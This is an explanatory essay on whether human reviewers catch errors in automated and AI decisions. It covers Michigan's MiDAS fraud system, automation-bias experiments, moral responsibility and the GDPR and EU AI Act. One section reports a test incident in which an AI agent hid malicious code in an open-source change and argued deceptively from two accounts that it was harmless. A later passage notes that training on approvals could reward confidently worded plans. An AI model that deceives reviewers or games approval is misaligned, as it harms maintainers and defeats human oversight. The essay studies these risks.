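From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. According to *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system sent a questionnaire when a claimant's records did not match an employer's. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it issued a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

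The Michigan case seems to offer the comparison that is usually missing, because staff took part in some decisions and not in others. According to the final figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In May 2017, Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% for cases the computer had handled alone and a reversal rate of about 44% for the cases with some staff involvement reviewed so far. The 93% comes from a partial count that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had reported in December 2016.

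Investigators did not necessarily cut the error rate by half. The agency did not choose their cases at random, and those cases may have had better evidence of fraud to begin with. The investigations also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If that contact is what prevented mistakes, a person who only read the file would have achieved less.

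Some of the human involvement was minimal. An examiner opened the case of one claimant in the lawsuit, Patti Jo Cahoo, and the system sent her a questionnaire that she says she never saw. Because she had not replied, the agency found more than a year later that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475. The court noted that staff could also decide cases using the same rules as the computer. An employee who treats silence as proof of fraud will take longer than a program that does so, but will reach the same result.

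A bad rule also explains most of the reversals in the cases that staff had handled. The agency had been averaging people's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January, lost their job and claimed benefits in February would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks they claimed for. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that when the agency had reviewed about half of these cases, it attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging. Only about 13% of the cases reviewed by then were reversed for any other reason, so the investigators may have been fairly good at applying the rules they were given.

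The figures may also understate what investigators achieved, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It left out cases in which an investigator cleared the claimant, where the investigator's review changed the result. A reversal also does not always mean that the original suspicion was baseless. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

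Investigators probably prevented some false findings, but the figures don't show how many. They do show that sending a case to a person did not guarantee a sound decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap that policymakers fall into when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The combination can have problems that neither had alone. Before MiDAS, a consulting company had advised the agency to have the system recommend decisions and an examiner review them, but an examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval. Under that arrangement, agreeing would have been less work than disagreeing, whatever the evidence in the file.

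### A rejected change to an open-source project

Review clearly changed an outcome in July 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source program for scanning networks. Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts and argued in detail that the change was harmless. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but he checked his suspicion with a chatbot and stood by it. The program's creator rejected the change "for security reasons".

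Demir could only warn, so the creator was the reviewer. The creator's refusal kept malicious code out of the project. Whether the creator would have refused without Demir's warning is unknown.

Demir had better conditions for review than the testers in Anthropic's study. He was examining a particular change that looked wrong to him, and he could get a second opinion before answering. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that a member of the public opened the suspect code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. This provided evidence that did not depend on what the change's author said. A person facing a permission prompt usually has only the command, and perhaps the agent's explanation of why it is needed.

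The incident is good evidence that a person can stop a harmful action that an AI system presents as harmless, but a single success cannot show how often people do so. AISI thought that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on people's vigilance.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are hard to catch partly because approving everything is usually right. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who approves them all is right 99.9% of the time, so approving comes to seem safe. The developer also gets little practice in recognising harmful commands. But rarity can't explain everything, because in the later blocks of the heart-sound experiment the AI was wrong at least four times in ten, and most of the physicians still didn't report noticing.

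Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

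In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who had already answered by themselves sometimes changed their answers after receiving a one-word recommendation. This suggests that anchoring is not the only problem, and that reviewers can also lack the confidence to keep an opinion they formed independently. Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has formed a view may therefore not be enough. DWP goes further by never showing its employees the fraud score, but this also prevents them from using the score when it is right.

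Fatigue makes all of this worse, and the work is demanding. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone using an AI agent is trying to get their own task done while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and predicting what each might lead to. People doing all this at once fall back on quick judgements, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Reviewers may also lose skills over a longer period. Bainbridge argued this about plant operators in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over a task get less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, the skills they need to check the result, and beginners may never acquire them. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's studies, some of which concern people using AI for their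 own writing rather than reviewing AI for months. The heart-sound experiment found that physicians' confidence fell while their unaided accuracy held steady, but it was far too short to test for skill loss.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate a page of results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. Their first point seems stronger, since some people do learn a lot about how an agent behaves by working with it every day. But they can learn which behaviours to distrust only if they find out about its mistakes.

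Poor review could also affect later systems. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their outputs. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it is confidently worded and easy to skim, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar plans. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not measured it. If it happens, approval rates could rise because the system has become better at getting approval from inattentive reviewers.

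## When is it fair to hold a reviewer responsible for the outcome?

A tired reviewer who approves a bad plan has made a mistake, but blaming them may be unfair. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they had control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing.

### Eight seconds or an hour

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend which claims to refuse as fraudulent. The system recommends refusing one because the claimant's bank statement shows an unexplained payment of £2,000. A letter on page 12 of the file says the money was a loan from the claimant's sister. The reviewer approves the refusal, so an honest claimant goes without the benefit.

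A reviewer with eight seconds per case gets through 450 cases an hour. They have some control, because they can press a button that stops the refusal. But nobody could find that letter in eight seconds, so the reviewer doesn't know there is a reason to press the button, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing the letter.

The reviewer might still deserve blame for something else. If the office makes reviewers sign a statement that they have read each file, this reviewer knowingly signs a false statement every eight seconds. How bad that is depends on what they would lose by refusing and whether they have told anyone that the job is impossible.

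Now suppose the reviewer has an hour and can refuse to approve anything they are unsure about. If they skip page 12, they still won't know about the loan, but this time ignorance is a poor excuse because they could easily have found out. The knowledge condition therefore has to cover what a person could reasonably have learned.

The time a reviewer had matters less than whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the particular error. Eight seconds is enough to notice that a bank statement has someone else's name on it, but an hour may not be enough to understand a large change to unfamiliar code. A reviewer may also have less authority than it seems. If an examiner needs a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, as consultants proposed in Michigan, the manager shares the control and some of the responsibility.

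Reviewers can also be wrong about how much they know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents were often highly confident after missing a defect that gave no visible sign, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct their confidence. A visible failure seemed to make them check more carefully for a while. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. These numbers are small, but the results suggest that a reviewer who sincerely reports having checked and felt sure may not have known enough.

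*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, they follow it even though they know about that evidence. The paper associates the weak form with negligence. An example is a reviewer who has an hour but never turns to the contrary evidence on page 12.

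In the strong form, the benefits reviewer reads the letter explaining the payment and refuses the claim anyway. This seems worse, since the reviewer has the knowledge and ignores it. But the physicians who gave up correct answers in the heart-sound experiment weren't obviously careless, since they had reason to trust the system. Blaming the benefits reviewer would be more reasonable, because the letter is much clearer evidence than a physician's own impression of a heart sound.

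The eight-second review can also mislead the claimant into believing that a person considered the case. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that seems to involve a person's judgement but is automatic. They warn that people who misunderstand how a decision was made lose a meaningful chance to contest it.

### The responsibility gap

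If the reviewer isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines learn from experience and then behave in ways that nobody who designed, deployed or operated them could control or foresee.
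3. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. So when such a machine causes harm in one of these ways, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that none of the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that resulted from the weapon's own choices. Because he also held that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

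Adding a human reviewer means that a person has approved the outcome, but this doesn't always close the responsibility gap. The first premise applies to reviewers too, so their approval doesn't make them responsible if they could neither foresee the harm nor prevent it.

One reply is that designers and deployers remain responsible, because they can foresee a rate of error even when they can't foresee each error. If the benefits office knows that its system wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants, and 100,000 honest people apply each year, it should expect to flag about 1,000 of them. It also knows how long its reviewers have to check each case, so the managers who chose this arrangement should expect it to harm some of those people.

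This reply seems right for kinds of error that people already know about or would have found with decent testing. It works less well when nobody had reason to expect the failure, or when hundreds of people each made a small, reasonable contribution to it. In those cases there may be nobody to blame, as in some accidents that don't involve AI, though someone may still be liable.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon might do. Some offices already work a little like this. For example, a minister may resign over a failure they had no personal part in.

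When a person volunteers to take the blame for the outcome, someone has to answer for it, but that doesn't mean the volunteer is at fault. The volunteer mainly provides accountability, and perhaps liability. It also matters who volunteers. A director who can demand more tests or cancel the system gets some control in exchange for the risk, while a clerk who signs the same promise because the job requires it takes on the risk without that control.

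### Judging the arrangement and judging the reviewer

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to describe an arrangement that would avoid a gap in responsibility. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase already common in debates about autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

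Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead when an individual overseer is effective at reducing risk. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through.
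- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

In the refused claim, the office's reason for using the system is to stop fraud without harming honest people. A system that treats every unexplained payment as fraud and ignores letters doesn't track that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system they are judging, so a reviewer with an hour can repair this failure, but one with eight seconds can't.

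A refusal could be traced to someone other than the reviewer, such as a director who knows that the system ignores letters and that reviewers have eight seconds, and who accepts having made both decisions. If no one in the office understands these things, the refusal fails the tracing condition, even though the approver's name is in the log.

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective human oversight, and the reviewer could fail any of them. The reviewer has causal power only if pressing the button stops the refusal. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Eight seconds is too short to understand the letter, so the reviewer lacks epistemic access to it. Self-control may fail too, since a reviewer working at that speed would see 3,600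 files in an eight-hour day, and hardly anyone could stay attentive throughout. The fourth condition concerns intentions. A reviewer with an hour per file could meet the other three and still be ineffective because they dislike the claimant's nationality.

Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, the prejudiced reviewer is fully responsible for the refusal, and the eight-second reviewer is not. An office that wants a person to blame must therefore give that person the same time, information and power it would give a reviewer it wanted to prevent errors.

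Responsibility is hard to judge when a system is nearly always right and its reviewers develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues write that this could be a failure of self-control or of intentions, but they leave open which. The difference matters because, on their definitions, a reviewer who lacks self-control isn't responsible, while one with poor intentions is. Perhaps the answer depends on whether an ordinary person could have stayed alert in that job.

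How responsible reviewers feel isn't enough to decide whether it is fair to hold them responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. People with one option made the best decisions but felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

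In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so someone with six options had no more control over that crash than someone with one. However, people may have had earlier crashes in mind when they answered. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer a choice that makes no difference. A reviewer given such a choice might feel responsible for something they could not have prevented.

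### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in this case the person is blamed and the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it stays intact. A related term, "liability sponge", describes someone who bears the legal consequences. An organisation can create such a role by accident if it gives a person formal authority and then automates most of what they would need to exercise it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

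The collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* shows how this can happen, and why it is hard to say how much of the blame was unfair. On 21 August 2017, the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. A year earlier, the US Navy had replaced the ship's steering controls with a touch-screen system from the defence company Northrop Grumman, partly so that fewer sailors could run the bridge.

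ProPublica reporters Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed what happened. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered him to hand speed control to a sailor at the next station. Steering control moved there as well. In the system's normal mode, both sailors would have had to confirm the steering transfer. But Sanchez distrusted the automated functions after months of faults and false alarms, and was using a backup mode in which one station could take over steering by itself.

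A small box of green text on the screens showed which station was steering, but neither sailor noticed it. The helmsman called out that he had lost steering. During the transfer, the controls for the two propeller shafts had also become separated, so when the other sailor reduced speed, only one shaft slowed and the ship turned sharply left. It hit the tanker three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

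The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide, dropped that charge just before his trial, and accepted a guilty plea to dereliction of duty. It also prosecuted Chief Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training sailors on the system but was not on the bridge at the time. According to USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018), Butler testified that his own training consisted of a tutorial of about an hour, followed by technical manuals. He had asked for technicians to come, but "they never showed". He pleaded guilty to dereliction, and the judge reduced his rank.

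The Navy also disciplined several admirals. But when Miller and colleagues published their investigation in December 2019, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the controls had faced any known consequences. The Navy had chosen Northrop Grumman to install the improved version.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. It listed the crew's errors as contributing factors. According to the board's findings, which PassageMaker reproduces, the touch-screen design had made those errors more likely, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

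A Navy spokesman told ProPublica that there was "no single cause" and maintained that the controls had not played a major role. Northrop Grumman also defended its system. But Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the Navy's sheet of lessons from the accident, lists the design of the controls among the failures.

Sanchez bears some of the blame. He had rejected advice to put extra crew on watch, and he ordered an unrehearsed change of controls in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Those decisions were within his control, and he knew the waters were dangerous. But he did not know that the backup mode removed a safeguard, and the manual on board was three years out of date. A captain also comes close to accepting responsibility in advance, since commanders by naval tradition answer for their ships.

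The case against Butler seems weaker. He told the court that he could have done more to train his sailors, and he could perhaps have refused to certify that they were ready. But he had little chance to learn what he was supposed to teach, and no power over the design. Elish's idea applies when someone's share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control, even if they are partly at fault, and that seems true of Butler.

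The *McCain* collision is a useful comparison because investigators examined the human errors and the design of the controls in unusual detail, although the controls were not AI and the sailors were operating them rather than reviewing their output. When someone approves an AI agent's harmful command at a permission prompt, the log will record who clicked, but it may take months of work to find out whether the prompt gave them a fair chance to notice the danger.

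### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

Reviewers might also check more carefully if they expect to have to explain themselves, which is a practical reason to hold them to account even if they don't deserve all the blame. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using students and a simulated flight task.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes another experiment in which the same research group used this task. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told some of them when to respond to an event, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of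 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the instructions were always accurate. The aid still raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.

In the accountability experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who expected to justify something narrower, such as their response times or how well they tracked the target, did not make fewer errors.

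This makes sense if people put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. It also suggests that an organisation could hold its reviewers strictly accountable and get no extra checking. For example, a reviewer whose manager asks only about cases per hour has a good reason to hurry.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same association among students. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the association doesn't show that managers can get people to check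 more carefully by making them feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little.

Later tests are few and mixed. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. One was the Skitka experiment. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students made more identification errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable.

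In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. Those who expected one shared more resources, but they did not rate themselves significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. Sharing resources is also a different skill from catching errors.

In the test closest to ordinary review work, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of recommendations from an AI system. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check the recommendations more. Telling them that the system could make errors did, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

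These results may be compatible with the Skitka experiment, because being told "you are responsible" is different from expecting to be asked for an explanation. A warning about errors also gives people a specific reason to look, and it helps them meet the knowledge condition, which telling them they are responsible does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes only that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. None of these experiments tested whether accountability improves the review of today's AI agents.

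The kind of accountability people face may matter as much as whether they face any. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a widespread view among researchers that holding people accountable for outcomes can make them anxious and less thorough, and that it is better to hold them accountable for how they decide. That would also be fairer to reviewers, who control how thoroughly they read a file but not whether it is complete.

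Holding reviewers accountable for their process can still lead to mistakes if they have to justify only one of the possible decisions. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let errors through because they don't think they could defend an override. An office could reduce this pressure by also asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen approvals.

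## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

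Because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an office could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve" on every automated recommendation.

### When a score counts as the decision

In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The benefits reviewer with eight seconds per file would probably not meet these requirements.

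The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

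The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as an automated decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a lender who didn't know how the score was made, and the agency that produced the score wouldn't have to explain it.

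After SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if a person acted last. It depends on how much the score determined the outcome, though the Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on it. The rate at which loan officers agree with the score can't settle this, just as an override rate can't show whether review is any good. It would be more useful to know what loan officers do when the file contradicts the score, how long they spend, and whether they need permission to disagree.

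Courts can reach different conclusions about the same reviewers. Uber maintained that its employees had decided to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it, finding that Uber had not shown its employees' part to be much more than symbolic.

Article 22 gives the rights to ask for human intervention and to contest the result only to people subject to solely automated decisions. If a reviewer does just enough that the decision no longer counts as solely automated, the claimant loses those rights, though they may still be able to appeal in some other way. Crootof and colleagues list "shielding decisions from challenge" among the ways law encourages organisations to put a person in the loop.

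### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about what counts.

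Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, described what it expects of reviewers in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation and not apply it as a matter of routine. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside all the available data and any other relevant factors.

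DWP employees seem to do fairly well on this test when they decide flagged requests for benefit advances, because they don't see the risk score and so can't copy it. Their involvement would be less meaningful if they had too little time or were under pressure to refuse.

The British rules are also more permissive than the EU's. Organisations can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British company with a nominal reviewer therefore has less reason to pretend that a person makes its decisions. It could drop the reviewer and offer a proper review to anyone who asks.

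That could be an improvement, because a reviewer who sees only contested cases has more time for each. But it helps only people who find out about the decision and know they can object. Someone like the Michigan claimant who says she never saw the agency's questionnaire could miss the chance to object.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, although a real reviewer does take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, which say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A tool that ranks applicants is still high-risk if a human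 resources manager approves the final hire, as Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

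- *Understand the system.* They should know what it can and can't do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- *Stay aware of automation bias*, especially when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on.
- *Interpret the output correctly*, using whatever tools are available for this.
- *Override it.* In any particular situation, they can decide not to use the system, or can disregard or reverse its output.
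- *Stop it.* They can intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

If the benefits office were in the EU, its reviewers would need to know what "high risk" on their screens means and that the system ignores letters. They would also need to be able to pay a claimant the system had marked for refusal, and to stop the system if it began to refuse everyone.

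Whether a reviewer can override or stop a system depends mostly on its design, so this is fairly easy to check. The reviewer's understanding and awareness are harder to guarantee, as the heart-sound experiment showed. A warning about errors helped in the experiment with job applicants, but a line about automation bias in a training manual may help much less than a warning given during the task.

Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them catches half of the false matches, a quarter get through when their mistakes are unrelated, but more get through when they make the same mistakes, as they could with someone who looks very like the suspect. EU or national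 law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

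Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so on paper an office could give a trained official full authority over 450 files an hour. To object, a regulator would have to argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the reviewer is or how to enforce the requirement. That is a little harsh, since Article 26 does say what qualifications the person needs. But *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes companies that assume an organisational chart is enough, even though a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned the job has the time or training for it.

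These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of either article. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

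Many older systems will stay exempt for longer, because a system already in use before the date that applies to it is covered only once its design changes significantly. If a company has put one unit of a model on the market before that date, it can keep selling identical units under the same exemption. A private bank could perhaps keep an old system outside the rules indefinitely, but a benefits office could not, because systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

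The same amendment softened a broader duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people assigned to oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

### Who pays when a reviewed decision causes harm?

The organisation usually pays any compensation. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation from an organisation that caused them financial loss or distress by breaking the regulation when it used their data. It can avoid paying if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In *GP v juris* (2024), a case about unwanted advertising, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can't avoid paying merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. The benefits office therefore couldn't avoid a claim under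 Article 82 by blaming its reviewer.

A wrong decision does not always breach the GDPR. If a reviewer had an hour, read everything and made an honest misjudgement, the person affected might have no claim under Article 82. They could still appeal, or sue under national rules on negligence or the liability of public bodies.

A reviewer who is an employee rarely pays damages personally, because in many legal systems employers are liable for the careless mistakes that employees make at work, and employers usually have more money and better insurance. Professionals are more exposed to liability. A patient may sue a physician who accepted an AI's wrong diagnosis, and the court would normally ask whether a reasonably competent physician would have accepted it too. Reviewers who don't have to pay can still be sacked or become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control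 over.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act bind providers and deployers and give the reviewer no duties. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the person harmed does not receive the money. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. Leaving the duties with organisations seems fairer, though, because they control the reviewer's time and information.

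Developers will face more claims under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The developer's liability to the injured person also isn't reduced because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective AI tool and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the developer can't pay the patient less because of the radiologist's mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

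The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or benefit, so it would not help the claimant whose sister lent them £2,000. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Crootof and colleagues list liability rules among both the laws that encourage organisations to keep a person in the loop and those that discourage it. For example, a company that sells a diagnostic tool may want a physician to confirm every result, because a court might then treat the physician's decision as the cause of any harm. A hospital, however, may worry that its log will show a physician overriding a correct warning, which would give a patient's lawyer evidence of carelessness that would not exist if the system had acted alone.

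Neither incentive depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A company could add a reviewer to help its case in court, even if that reviewer is useless as a safeguard, or remove a good reviewer because their rare mistakes are easy to prove.

### Adding a person to a faulty system

Well-meaning lawmakers can make a similar mistake. They add a person to supply what an algorithm lacks, such as compassion or common sense, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But people may behave differently when they work with a machine, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists that engineers used in the 1950s to divide work between people and machines ("men are better at, machines are better at").

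Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the person and the AI as one system, including its design, its staff and the organisation around it, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They are neither for nor against putting a person in the loop. They criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do. The final Act partly meets this criticism by requiring deployers to choose competent people and support them.

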